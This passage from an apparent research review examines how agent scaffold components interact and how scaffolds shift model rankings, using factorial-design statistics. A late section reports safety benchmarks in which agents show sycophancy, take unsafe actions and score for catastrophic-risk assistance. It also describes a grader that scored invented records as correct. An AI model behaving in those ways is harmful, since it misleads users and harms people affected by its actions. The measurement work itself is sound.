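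Greedy selection can still fail when components are complements. *HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a step that checks the agent's work, which may also require the agent to store more information and follow a different stopping rule. In the paper's system, a coding agent can rewrite the whole scaffold at once, and the search keeps earlier designs so it can return to them. After 15 attempts per benchmark with GPT-5.4-mini, the system's scaffolds averaged 69.5% on six benchmarks.

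A rival method, Meta-Harness, averaged 65.5% with the same number of attempts. It can also rewrite a whole scaffold, so the comparison doesn't test whether changing several parts together helps. The comparison is better evidence that keeping earlier designs helps, but Hong and colleagues also gave their coding agent a library of ready-made components, which may explain some of the gain.

### Results with stronger models

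With Llama 3.1 70B, tool use alone was no longer the best agent on HotpotQA. It scored 0.369, and adding the other components separately raised that score by 0.072 for reflection, 0.043 for memory, 0.030 for planning and 0.022 for structured reasoning. These gains sum to 0.167, but adding all four at once raised the score by only 0.003. If these results are reliable, the components are strong substitutes, and a team that approved each one after a separate test would gain almost nothing from using them all. But Liu ran each combination only once with this model, and the gap between the best set and the full one could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

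With Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model from 2025, the differences almost disappeared. Liu reports scores between 0.395 and 0.398 for eight combinations. A stronger model may cope better with instructions it doesn't need. Questions with a four-step limit may also leave these components little to do. Haiku's scores were below the 0.441 that the best agents reached with Llama 3.1 70B, so the similar scores don't mean that the agents had reached the maximum.

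A component's wording and position also matter. When Liu paraphrased the prompts in three ways, tool use alone beat the full set each time, but the rankings of six combinations agreed only weakly between versions (correlations of 0.14 to 0.49). In a preliminary test, changing the order of the planning and tool-use blocks produced a 62% difference between the best and worst results. Each test of "planning" in this study therefore covers one paragraph in one position, and provides little evidence about a planning module with its own code or about tasks that take hundreds of steps.

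### Larger tests of additivity

*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two paragraphs of instructions on far more tasks. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B to do household chores in ALFWorld, a text game. One paragraph gave advice for the type of chore and the other gave general advice. The table shows average success on 2,133 tasks over three seeds.

| | No general advice | General advice |
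|---|---|---|
| No advice on the chore | 41.70% | 49.21% |
| Advice on the chore | 62.01% | 65.70% |

If the gains were additive, the agent with both paragraphs would have reached 69.52%. It fell 3.8 points short, and the interaction was negative with all three seeds (−2.6, −5.9 and −3.0). An additive model approximates the pair's combined gain of 24 points fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the general advice, which added 7.5 points alone and only 3.7 alongside the other paragraph.

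Jiang and colleagues also tested whether prompt length alone affects results. Meaningless text as long as the two paragraphs gave 41.4%, almost the same as no advice. Liu tried a similar control, but the agents with padding scored only about 0.03, much like agents without tool use, so that control doesn't show how extra text affects an agent that can use its tools.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of five instruction modules on short questions. They found no average effect or pairwise interaction distinguishable from chance. Only 19 questions got right answers with some combinations and wrong answers with others. This is weak support for additivity, because the effects of components that do almost nothing will always seem additive.

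The same report shows how a component's value can change between versions of a system. One feature lets a coding agent store several future actions and carry them out without consulting the model again. Letting the agent reuse a stored plan, instead of discarding it after one use, cut token use by 27%. In an earlier version of the system, the same change raised token use by about 2%. The surrounding system may explain the difference, but the researchers ran each task only once per condition, and both estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

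### Do changes in behaviour add up?

The way an agent works can change without changing its success rate. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (*Agent Behavior Maps*, 2026) therefore asked whether components affect an agent's likely actions additively. They calculated how probable each action in a set of recorded runs would have been for an agent with a given model and scaffold. They defined the agent's position as the list of these log-probabilities, minus their average. Adding a component shifts that position, and two components are additive if adding both shifts it by the sum of their separate shifts.

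Suppose only two actions are recorded, and planning shifts an agent by (2, 0) while reasoning shifts it by (0, 2). The predicted shift for both together is (2, 2). If the measured shift is (1.5, 1.5), it has the predicted direction, so the cosine between the two is 1, but it is only 75% as long.

The researchers tested 12 scaffolds, built from two ways of handling old messages, a step that rewrites the plan before each action, and a step that writes out reasoning. They ran 12 open models on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and six of those models on ALFWorld and on SWE-Bench, a set of software problems from GitHub. The relative error in the table is the size of the prediction's error divided by the size of the measured shift.

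| Benchmark | Cosine, two components | Relative error, two components | Relative error, three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.25 |

Fujikawa and colleagues describe the effects as approximately additive, with an accuracy that depends on the components and the environment. That is reasonable for τ-bench, although the typical prediction is still off by nearly half the size of the real change. It overstates how additive the effects are in ALFWorld, where adding up the separate shifts is barely more accurate than predicting no effect at all (a relative error of exactly 1) for two components, and less accurate for three.

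On τ-bench, planning and reasoning added up worst of any pair. Their joint shift was typically only 74% as long as the sum of their separate shifts predicted, perhaps because both make the model write about the task before it acts. Even when components' shifts do add up, their effects on success rates may not, because these results concern the probability of recorded actions, and a small shift in one crucial action could decide whether a task succeeds.

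### Components that do the same job

*YouRA* (2026) describes an agent that carries out research projects and tests it with stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6), removing one component at a time. Removing any one of the tools, the reflection step, the stored project record or the separate controller lowered the score significantly. So components can still matter for a capable model when the task is long. But the tests could not rank the four components, and they don't show how the components interact, since no run removed two at once.

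*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a remove-one test can miss. An agent's run fails if its history outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The researchers tested two remedies. Trimming replaces old tool outputs with short notes and lets the agent retrieve the originals, while summarising condenses old messages. The table shows the share of 500 SWE-Bench problems that a 550-billion-parameter model solved.

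| Context window (tokens) | Neither | Trimming | Summarising | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4% | 53.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% | −50.0 |
| 64,000 | 29.4% | 64.6% | 65.8% | 63.4% | −37.6 |
| 96,000 | 51.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% | −16.2 |
| 128,000 | 59.8% | 67.4% | 65.8% | 65.8% | −7.6 |

At the smallest window, removing summarising from the agent with both remedies lowers the success rate by 2 points, and removing trimming raises it by almost 3, but removing both lowers it by 49. Either remedy is enough to keep the history within the window, so the second adds nothing to the success rate. It can still save money, and the agents with both were the cheapest on average across models and benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because trimming starts earlier when the agent also has summarising, but that is unlikely to explain an interaction of 50 points.

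The interaction shrinks as the context window grows, because fewer runs need either remedy. Managing the history would seem to hardly matter in a test at 128,000 tokens, while in a test at 32,000 the agent would seem unable to work without it.

Fan and colleagues also removed the planning module and replaced the specialised tools with a plain command line. They tested each change only on its own, against the same baseline agent with the largest window, so the experiment can't measure how planning and tools interact. For the smallest model, with 30 billion parameters, the two changes lowered the success rate on SWE-Bench by 11.6 and 15.0 points. These losses add up to more than the full agent's success rate of 25.2%, so either they overlap or an agent with both changes would solve nothing.

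The value of planning depended heavily on the model. It helped the smallest model, apparently by making runs less likely to stop early. The share of runs that ended without any edit to the code fell from 69% to 28%. With the 550-billion-parameter model, planning cut the cost per task by 30%. The success rate was 2.0 points lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

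## Do scaffolds change which model looks better?

A score on an agent benchmark measures a model and a scaffold together. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a planning module helped a small model, but not a large one, solve more problems. Whole scaffolds can also help some models more than others, and when they do, the choice of scaffold can determine which model scores higher.

### Splitting a score into parts

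To measure how much the scaffold matters, researchers can run every model in every scaffold several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split each score in such a grid into five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model effect is a model's average score across all scaffolds minus the overall mean. The scaffold effect is a scaffold's average score across all models minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. Run-to-run variation is the difference between one run's score and its pair's average.

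Suppose two models have these average scores in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 62 | 64 | 63 |
| Average | 66 | 62 | 64 |

Model A has an effect of +1 and scaffold X has an effect of +2, so without an interaction A would score 67 in X. It scores 70, which makes the interaction +3. In the other three cells it is also 3 points, up or down. (The four-score formula used for two components gives 12 here, because it adds up all four of these deviations.)

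Model A wins by 8 points with scaffold X and loses by 4 with scaffold Y. The scaffold effect doesn't cause this reversal, because it raises or lowers both models' scores equally. With two models and two scaffolds, the ranking reverses only when the interaction is larger than the model effect, as it is here. A large score difference between two scaffolds doesn't show that they change which model looks better, and even a small interaction can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

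Each effect's share of the variation among the four scores is proportional to its square. The squares are 1 for the model, 4 for the scaffold and 9 for the interaction, so the shares are 7%, 29% and 64%.

### Ten models in seven scaffolds

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The scaffolds included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and several open-source ones. The table shows some of the average scores, out of 100.

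| Model | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 25.9 |

Kimi K3 ranked third of the ten models in OpenCode and ninth in Claude Code. The top rank was much more stable, with GPT-5.6 Sol first in six of the seven scaffolds. Six of the scaffolds produced the best score for at least one model.

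Across all 70 averages, the model accounts for about 51% of the variation, the scaffold for 11% and the interaction between them for 38%. The interaction share includes chance variation because each combination ran only once. It also depends heavily on Qwen3.8-27B. Without that model, the interaction share falls to roughly 17%, the model share rises to roughly 71% and the scaffold share stays at roughly 11%.

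Qwen struggled in Goose partly because it kept calling tools that Goose doesn't have. In 261 runs that the researchers inspected, it made 69 such calls, nearly all of them attempts to read a file with a "read" command. Other models used Goose's command line to read text files instead. Qwen made no calls to missing tools in OpenCode, which has a "read" command. The bad calls affected only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap.

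Yao and colleagues also tested whether choosing a separate scaffold for each model improves results. They chose the scaffolds using some of the tasks and measured performance on the rest. Separate scaffolds raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points over a single shared scaffold, from a base of about a quarter, but changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. Much of the interaction between model and scaffold comes from a few bad pairings, and a good shared scaffold such as OpenCode already avoids the worst of them.

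### Interactions that cancel in an average

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four scaffolds and four models with four repetitions of every task. The benchmarks included SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 software problems, and LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. The table shows average scores for two of the models.

| Benchmark | Model | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
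| SWE-bench-45 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 |
| LOCA-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3 | 87.0 | 21.0 |

On the software problems, DeepSeek leads in Codex and MiniMax leads in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, the order is reversed in both scaffolds. DeepSeek's 5.6-point lead in Codex could easily be chance on 45 tasks, but the interactions are large, at +36 points on the software problems and −46 on LOCA-Bench by the four-score formula.

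Switching between Codex and OpenCode reverses which model leads on each benchmark, but averaging the two benchmarks hides this. On average, MiniMax leads by 15 points in Codex and by 10 in OpenCode, and the interaction shrinks to −5, so the choice of scaffold appears to have little effect on the comparison.

The same kind of cancellation appears in how often agents finish normally and submit something a grader can score, correct or not. Kimi K2.7's finish rate in Codex was 17.6 points below the additive prediction on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench, yet the deviation averaged 0.1 points over six benchmarks. Finishing normally is a poor measure of success, however. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks that run over several simulated days, Kimi finished every attempt in Codex but scored 12, while in OpenCode it finished 88% and scored 70.

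### How the shares depend on the task

*MedicalHarness* tested five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. It used three seeds, which made it possible to separate the interaction between model and scaffold from run-to-run variation. The shares below are for average scores in each type of task.

| Type of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
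| Finding facts in long records | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Processing clinical data | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Working in a web browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation on average, and for 40% when the agent has to search long records. The best scaffold differed from model to model, but most leads were small. Only two of the 20 leads were distinguishable from chance, and both belonged to Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B.

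On calculation and record search, the scaffolds mostly affected whether the agent gave an answer. A model's answer rate differed by as much as 0.54 between scaffolds, but on questions it answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that looks bad at medicine in one scaffold may have run out of time before answering.

### Why a ten-point gap can explain 1% of the variance

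Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report much smaller shares. They ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks, with one attempt for each combination. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.4%. None of these explained the remaining 65%.

These are shares of the variance in single attempts, which is far larger than the variance in average scores. Suppose one scaffold solves 45% of tasks and another solves 55%. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of single attempts across both scaffolds is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each scaffold's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance due to the scaffold is 0.05² = 0.0025. That is only 1% of the total, although most developers would care a lot about a gap of ten percentage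 points.

Averaging over 642 tasks removes most of the luck and all the differences in difficulty, since every agent faces the same tasks. The model accounts for about 80% of the variation among the nine average scores, the scaffold for 9% and their interaction for 11%. These shares are fairly close to those from the medical tasks after excluding run-to-run variation.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
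|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Inkling came last in every scaffold, though its score varied by 7.5 points. The other two models swapped places in Pi, but the gap there was only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Both solve around 96% of the tasks, so no scaffold could have improved their scores by much.

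### The choice of models and scaffolds to compare

Shares of variation also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for models of similar ability on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software problems, with two runs each:

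| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. But the models were chosen because they had similar scores on a public leaderboard, while the scaffolds were built to range from one that can't retry a failed step to one that checks its own work and returns to earlier states. This design will make the scaffold look important. It suits the study's argument, which is about closely matched models, but the 7.8 figure doesn't apply to models in general.

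Fuller scaffolds helped every model, and the choice of scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation among the nine averages. The choice of model accounts for 3%, and the interaction between the two accounts for the rest. The researchers count six rank reversals in nine comparisons, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. They also collect much larger gaps from leaderboards and company reports. As they acknowledge, different teams built those scaffolds with different budgets, so the cause of the gaps is unclear.

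The medical study also shows how much the choice of models matters. Across all five models, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance in record search as changing the model. With only the three models in the study's main results, the ratio was 1.45.

### A new scaffold or just another run?

Many published score gaps come from one run of each model and scaffold combination. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared switching scaffolds with rerunning the same scaffold. They tested seven models in three scaffolds on the 45 hardest problems in a version of SWE-Bench. At the median, switching scaffolds changed the outcome on 13% of the problems, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%.

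They also tested four of the models on 445 other problems from the same set. The table gives the share solved in each scaffold's first run. Claude Opus 5.5's shares are based on the 391 problems it completed in all three scaffolds.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 78.2% | 79.3% |
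| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 69.7% | 71.5% |

The models rank in the same order in all three scaffolds. Model and scaffold still interact, because Qwen3.8-27B scores 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode and DeepSeek shows no such drop. Liu and Han link the drop to OpenCode not continuing answers that hit the length limit. The gap between the models is large enough that the drop doesn't change their order.

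Two closely matched models did swap places on the 45 hardest problems. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 over two runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20.5. In OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 27 in both runs, and HY4-Preview averaged 22.5. Each lead is about 10 percentage points, but Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 problems detects a 12-point difference between two scaffolds only about half the time. The swap suggests that the scaffold can change which model looks better, but chance could also explain it.

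A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also create large gaps in scores. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The best scaffold doesn't always depend on the model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven scaffolds, and Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models tested.

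### When the scaffold does the model's work

A scaffold can also erase a ranking rather than reverse it. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service and clean them up. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

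The grader was also faulty. It checked the submission's format and the agent's own report, so invented records scored as highly as correct ones (0.987 out of 1). The researchers tried all four combinations of the old and new scaffold with the old and new grader. Fixing only the grader left every model tied, because the old scaffold still made the decisions. When the new scaffold let the models make the decisions, the old grader misgraded their failures. With both changes, scores in a larger set of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two repairs are complements, so testing only the new grader would have shown no benefit.

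### Do safety scores carry over?

Developers often measure a model's safety by asking it questions directly, then release it inside a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, collecting 60,112 scored answers. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

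Averaged over models and tests, the scaffold that had the model reason step by step and the one that used several agents each lowered the safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points. Even so, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in single answers, for the same reason that a ten-point gap can explain 1%.

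The averages again hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone who tested only one of these models and assumed the other would respond the same way would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

Part of the map-reduce effect may come from how it was measured. When the scaffold split up multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies answered open questions instead. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking otherwise identical questions in open form, and grading them differently, shifted most scores by about 5 to 20 points. The changes under map-reduce therefore don't necessarily mean that the models became less honest or more biased.

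*ShellBench* (2026) reports that the scaffold had little effect overall on how often agents succeeded at everyday tasks, but a clear effect on what they did. On average, its eleven models made 59% more tool calls in Claude Code than they did across all the scaffolds, which gave them more chances to take a harmful action.

*ClawsBench* (2026) measures the rates of success and unsafe actions in simulated workplaces. The table shows how each rate changed, in percentage points, when a model moved from OpenClaw to its developer's own scaffold. The benchmark's two optional supports for the agent were either both off or both on.

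| Model | Success, supports off | Unsafe actions, supports off | Success, supports on | Unsafe actions, supports on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2 | 0 | +2 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10 | +1 | +5 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +17 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +29 | +10 | +6 | +3 |

For the two Claude models, unsafe actions hardly changed even when success rose by 10 or 17 points. GPT-5.4 became both more successful and less safe. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found the same pattern for GPT-5.4 in Codex and attributed the lower safety to the model taking more actions there. Gemini's unsafe actions rose by 10 points for a different reason. Its own scaffold has a safety mechanism that lets actions through when the mechanism fails. The rise appeared only with the supports on, so the scaffold's effect on safety depends on other parts of the agent as well as on the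 model.

Refusal rates can miss such differences when they are already zero and can't fall further. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether command-line agents will help with serious real-world harm. The models refused nothing in either of two scaffolds, but several scored higher for catastrophic risk in OpenClaw than in the other. GLM-4.5's score rose from 60.7 to 71.0, and Qwen3-235B's rose from 57.7 to 70.7.

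The ranking of scaffolds can also depend on the length of the test. *AgentHazard* (2026) ran one Qwen model in three scaffolds and measured harmful behaviour as the steps of a task accumulated. The rate was highest in Claude Code at the earliest stage, but it rose much faster in the other two scaffolds, and Claude Code ended up with the lowest rate. These agent studies compare one scaffold with another, so unlike Gringras's experiment they don't show how far a bare model's score carries over to a scaffold.

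## Which experimental designs hold up, and what do they cost?

Khatri and colleagues never trained a model that lacked both CISPO and the precision fix, so their results can't confirm that the two overlap. Fan and colleagues never ran an agent that lacked both the planning module and the specialised tools. Testing one more configuration would have helped in each case, but the number of possible configurations doubles with each added component, so researchers have to choose which ones to run.

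The table compares the main designs. A run is one measurement of one configuration, such as training a model or scoring an agent on a benchmark, and the run counts exclude repeats. The last two rows are fractional factorial designs, which test only a balanced selection of the possible combinations. Their run counts come from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

| Design | What it can detect | What it assumes | Runs, 5 components | Runs, 10 components |
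|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove-one | Each effect in the full system | The other components will stay | 6 | 11 |
| Add-one | Each effect in the bare system | The other components will stay out | 6 | 11 |
| Both together | Whether an effect differs between the two systems | Interactions don't cancel | 12 | 22 |
| All pairs, added to the bare system | Each pair's interaction with the rest absent | Larger groups don't interact | 16 | 56 |
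| Full factorial | Every effect and interaction | Nothing about interactions | 32 | 1,024 |
| Fractional, higher resolution | Main effects and pairwise interactions | Interactions among three or more are small | 16 | 128 |
| Fractional, lowest resolution | Main effects only | Pairwise interactions are small too | 8 | 16 |

Running remove-one and add-one tests together takes few runs and can show that a component's value depends on the others, but not which others. It can also miss the dependence. If A is worth 4 points more when B is present and 4 points less when C is present, the two interactions cancel and A gets the same credit in both tests.

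The compute each run takes matters as much as the number of runs. Gong and colleagues could score 141 attention heads in under six seconds, while each of Khatri and colleagues' remove-one runs took 16,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing five components would take 96,000 GPU-hours with remove-one tests, 256,000 with a 16-run fractional factorial and 512,000 with a full factorial.

Full factorials grow faster still when components have more than two settings. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses six factors, including the agent, the task and the reasoning effort. Four have two settings and two have three, which makes 144 combinations. The researchers ran each combination once. Averages over many combinations can still be precise, but with one run per combination, the researchers can't measure how much one configuration's score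 varies from run to run.

### Sixteen combinations out of 32

Sengupta's study of five changes to a small language model shows how a fractional factorial works. Each change counts as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. Sengupta ran only the combinations whose five numbers multiply to +1, meaning that an even number of changes are off. These are the five single changes, the ten sets of three, and all five together.

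The selection is balanced. For example, the gate is on in eight of the 16 combinations, and each other change is on in four of those eight. Subtracting the average loss without the gate from the average loss with it therefore cancels the other changes' separate effects.

The saving has a cost, which shows up when the settings of the other four changes are multiplied together:

| Combination | Gate | Muon | Extra normalisation | Experts | Hybrid | Product of the last four |
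|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Muon only | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gate, Muon, experts | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Muon, experts, hybrid | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| All five | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The gate column and the last column are identical in these five rows and in the other eleven. An analyst would use the last column to measure the four-way interaction, which is the part of the result that depends on Muon, normalisation, experts and hybrid all at once and is left over after the smaller effects. In statistical terms, the gate's effect is therefore aliased with this interaction, meaning that the same subtraction measures both and gives their sum.

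Sengupta measured +0.0018 nats for the gate, but that figure is the sum of the gate's effect and a four-way interaction. The gate's effect could be near zero with no four-way interaction, or −0.010 with a four-way interaction of about +0.012. Repeating the 16 runs would measure the sum more precisely without separating its parts. Pairwise interactions have the same problem, since the interaction between the gate and Muon is aliased with the three-way interaction among the other changes.

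The 16 combinations include the full model, but they also leave out the plain model and all five models with exactly one change removed. As Sengupta points out, the gate's near-zero average effect doesn't show whether removing it from the full model would help. The measured effects imply that adding the gate to the other four changes would raise the loss by about 0.003 nats, but a team planning to ship the full model should run it with and without the gate.

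The fractional factorial design gives more precise estimates than add-one tests. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss between repeated runs of one configuration. An add-one test compares one run with another, so its standard error is √2 σ, or about 1.4σ. The fractional design compares eight runs with eight others, so its standard error is √(1/8 + 1/8) σ = 0.5σ. To match that with add-one tests, a researcher would have to run all six configurations eight times each, for a total of 48 runs. Testing all pairs of five components also takes 16 runs, but its standard error for an interaction is twice that of the fractional design.

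### How much a smaller fraction can mislead

*The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) sets out the theory of these designs. Statisticians grade them by resolution, which indicates which effects they mix. In a resolution V design such as Sengupta's, any two mixed effects involve at least five components between them, so single-component effects mix only with interactions of four or more components, and pairwise interactions only with those of three or more. At resolution IV, pairwise interactions mix with each other, and at resolution III, single-component effects mix with pairwise interactions.

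An example in the NIST handbook shows how serious the last kind can be. It has three factors, and their eight combinations gave results of 33, 63, 41, 57, 57, 51, 59 and 53. The handbook calculates the three main effects from half of the runs and says the other half would give similar but slightly different estimates. The table compares both halves with the full set.

| Factor | All eight runs | First half | Second half |
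|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 8.5 | 8 | 9 |
| X2 | 1.5 | 16 | −13 |
| X3 | 6.5 | 10 | 3 |

The remark is true of X1 but badly wrong for X2. X2 looks like the most important factor in the first half, has the opposite sign in the second, and hardly matters in the full set, where its effect is 1.5. In these four-run designs, X2 is aliased with the interaction between X1 and X3, which is −14.5 on the same scale. The estimate for X2 is therefore 1.5 minus the interaction in the first half, or 16, and 1.5 plus the interaction in the second, or −13.

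A resolution III design can screen many components when there is good reason to expect small interactions. It is a poor choice for an agent with two tools that do the same job. NIST recommends resolution V or higher for studying interactions.

Even these designs become large with dozens of components. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) instead draws combinations at random, including each component with a chosen probability, called its "dosage". Depending on the dosages, the result resembles a full or a fractional factorial design.

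### Estimating chance variation

Sengupta's 16 results were just enough to calculate an overall average, five single effects and ten pairwise effects, with none left over to estimate how much the loss varies by chance. The first analysis used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their typical size as noise. It implied a standard deviation between runs of about 0.020 nats.

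Sengupta then ran every combination again with a second seed, and ran one of them five times in total. The differences between repeats gave a standard deviation of 0.0036, so the first estimate had been almost six times too high. Lenth's method had counted many real effects as noise. On the first estimate, only the experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out from chance. With the repeats, extra normalisation and several interactions did too.

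An analyst who assumes that most interactions are zero may miss the ones that exist. The second set of runs doubled the compute but replaced that assumption with a measurement. Two seeds are still few, and models with the same seed saw the same training data in the same order, so their errors may not be independent.

### The price of precision

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects, and a two-by-two experiment shows by how much. Suppose each of the four cells has n runs, with standard deviation σ. The main effect of A is the average of the 2n runs with A minus the average of the 2n runs without it. Variances add, so

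variance of main effect = σ²/2n + σ²/2n = σ²/n

The interaction adds and subtracts four cell averages, each with variance σ²/n:

variance of interaction = 4σ²/n

The standard errors are the square roots of the variances, σ/√n for the main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. Halving a standard error takes four times the runs, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the runs to reach the same ratio to its standard error. If the interaction is half as large, that ratio starts at a quarter of the main effect's, and matching it takes 4² = 16 times the runs.

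*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows that an experiment with an 80% chance of finding a significant main effect has only a 10% chance of finding an interaction half that size. The interactions that do reach significance will look, on average, more than three times as large as they are, because only an overestimate can pass the threshold.

The medical paper *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes that follow the same pattern. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 people, one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

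For an agent that solves about half its tasks, a single attempt has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point main effect requires a standard error of 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points. That takes 784 attempts in each of the four cells, or 3,136 in all. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take 12,544 attempts, and a 2.5-point one about 50,000. Giving every configuration the same tasks reduces these numbers, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

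Sengupta's margin of error is the same for single changes and for pairs because the figure listed for a pair is half the interaction as the four-score formula defines it. A listed value of 0.012 nats therefore means that one change alters the other's benefit by 0.024 nats. Doubling the value also doubles its standard error, so the results are consistent with the rule.

Gelman stresses that the factor of 16 also depends on the interaction being small. If a treatment adds 40 points in one group and nothing in the other, its main effect is 20 and the interaction is 40, and both are equally easy to detect. Strong substitutes follow this pattern. In Fan and colleagues' agent with the smallest context window, trimming old messages had an average effect of about 22 points, and its interaction with summarising was −50. An experiment large enough to detect the average effect would also have detected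 the interaction. So an experiment sized for main effects is often large enough to detect the interactions most likely to cause a bad decision, provided the researcher runs all four cells.

### A large effect that a second seed could match

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) shows why a convincing p-value doesn't replace repeated training. The study repaired a 1.1-billion-parameter language model that had failed to learn to call tools. A small factorial experiment varied the training data (narrow or diverse) and the learning rate (low or high). The tests included 72 questions that the model should answer without calling a tool.

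At the low learning rate, the model trained on diverse data answered 58.3% of these questions without calling a tool, compared with 37.5% for the model trained on narrow data. This 20.8-point gap was the largest useful contrast in the experiment. Answers had to be coherent but didn't have to be correct. Fifteen questions that the narrow-data model failed were passed by the diverse-data model, and none went the other way (p = 0.00006).

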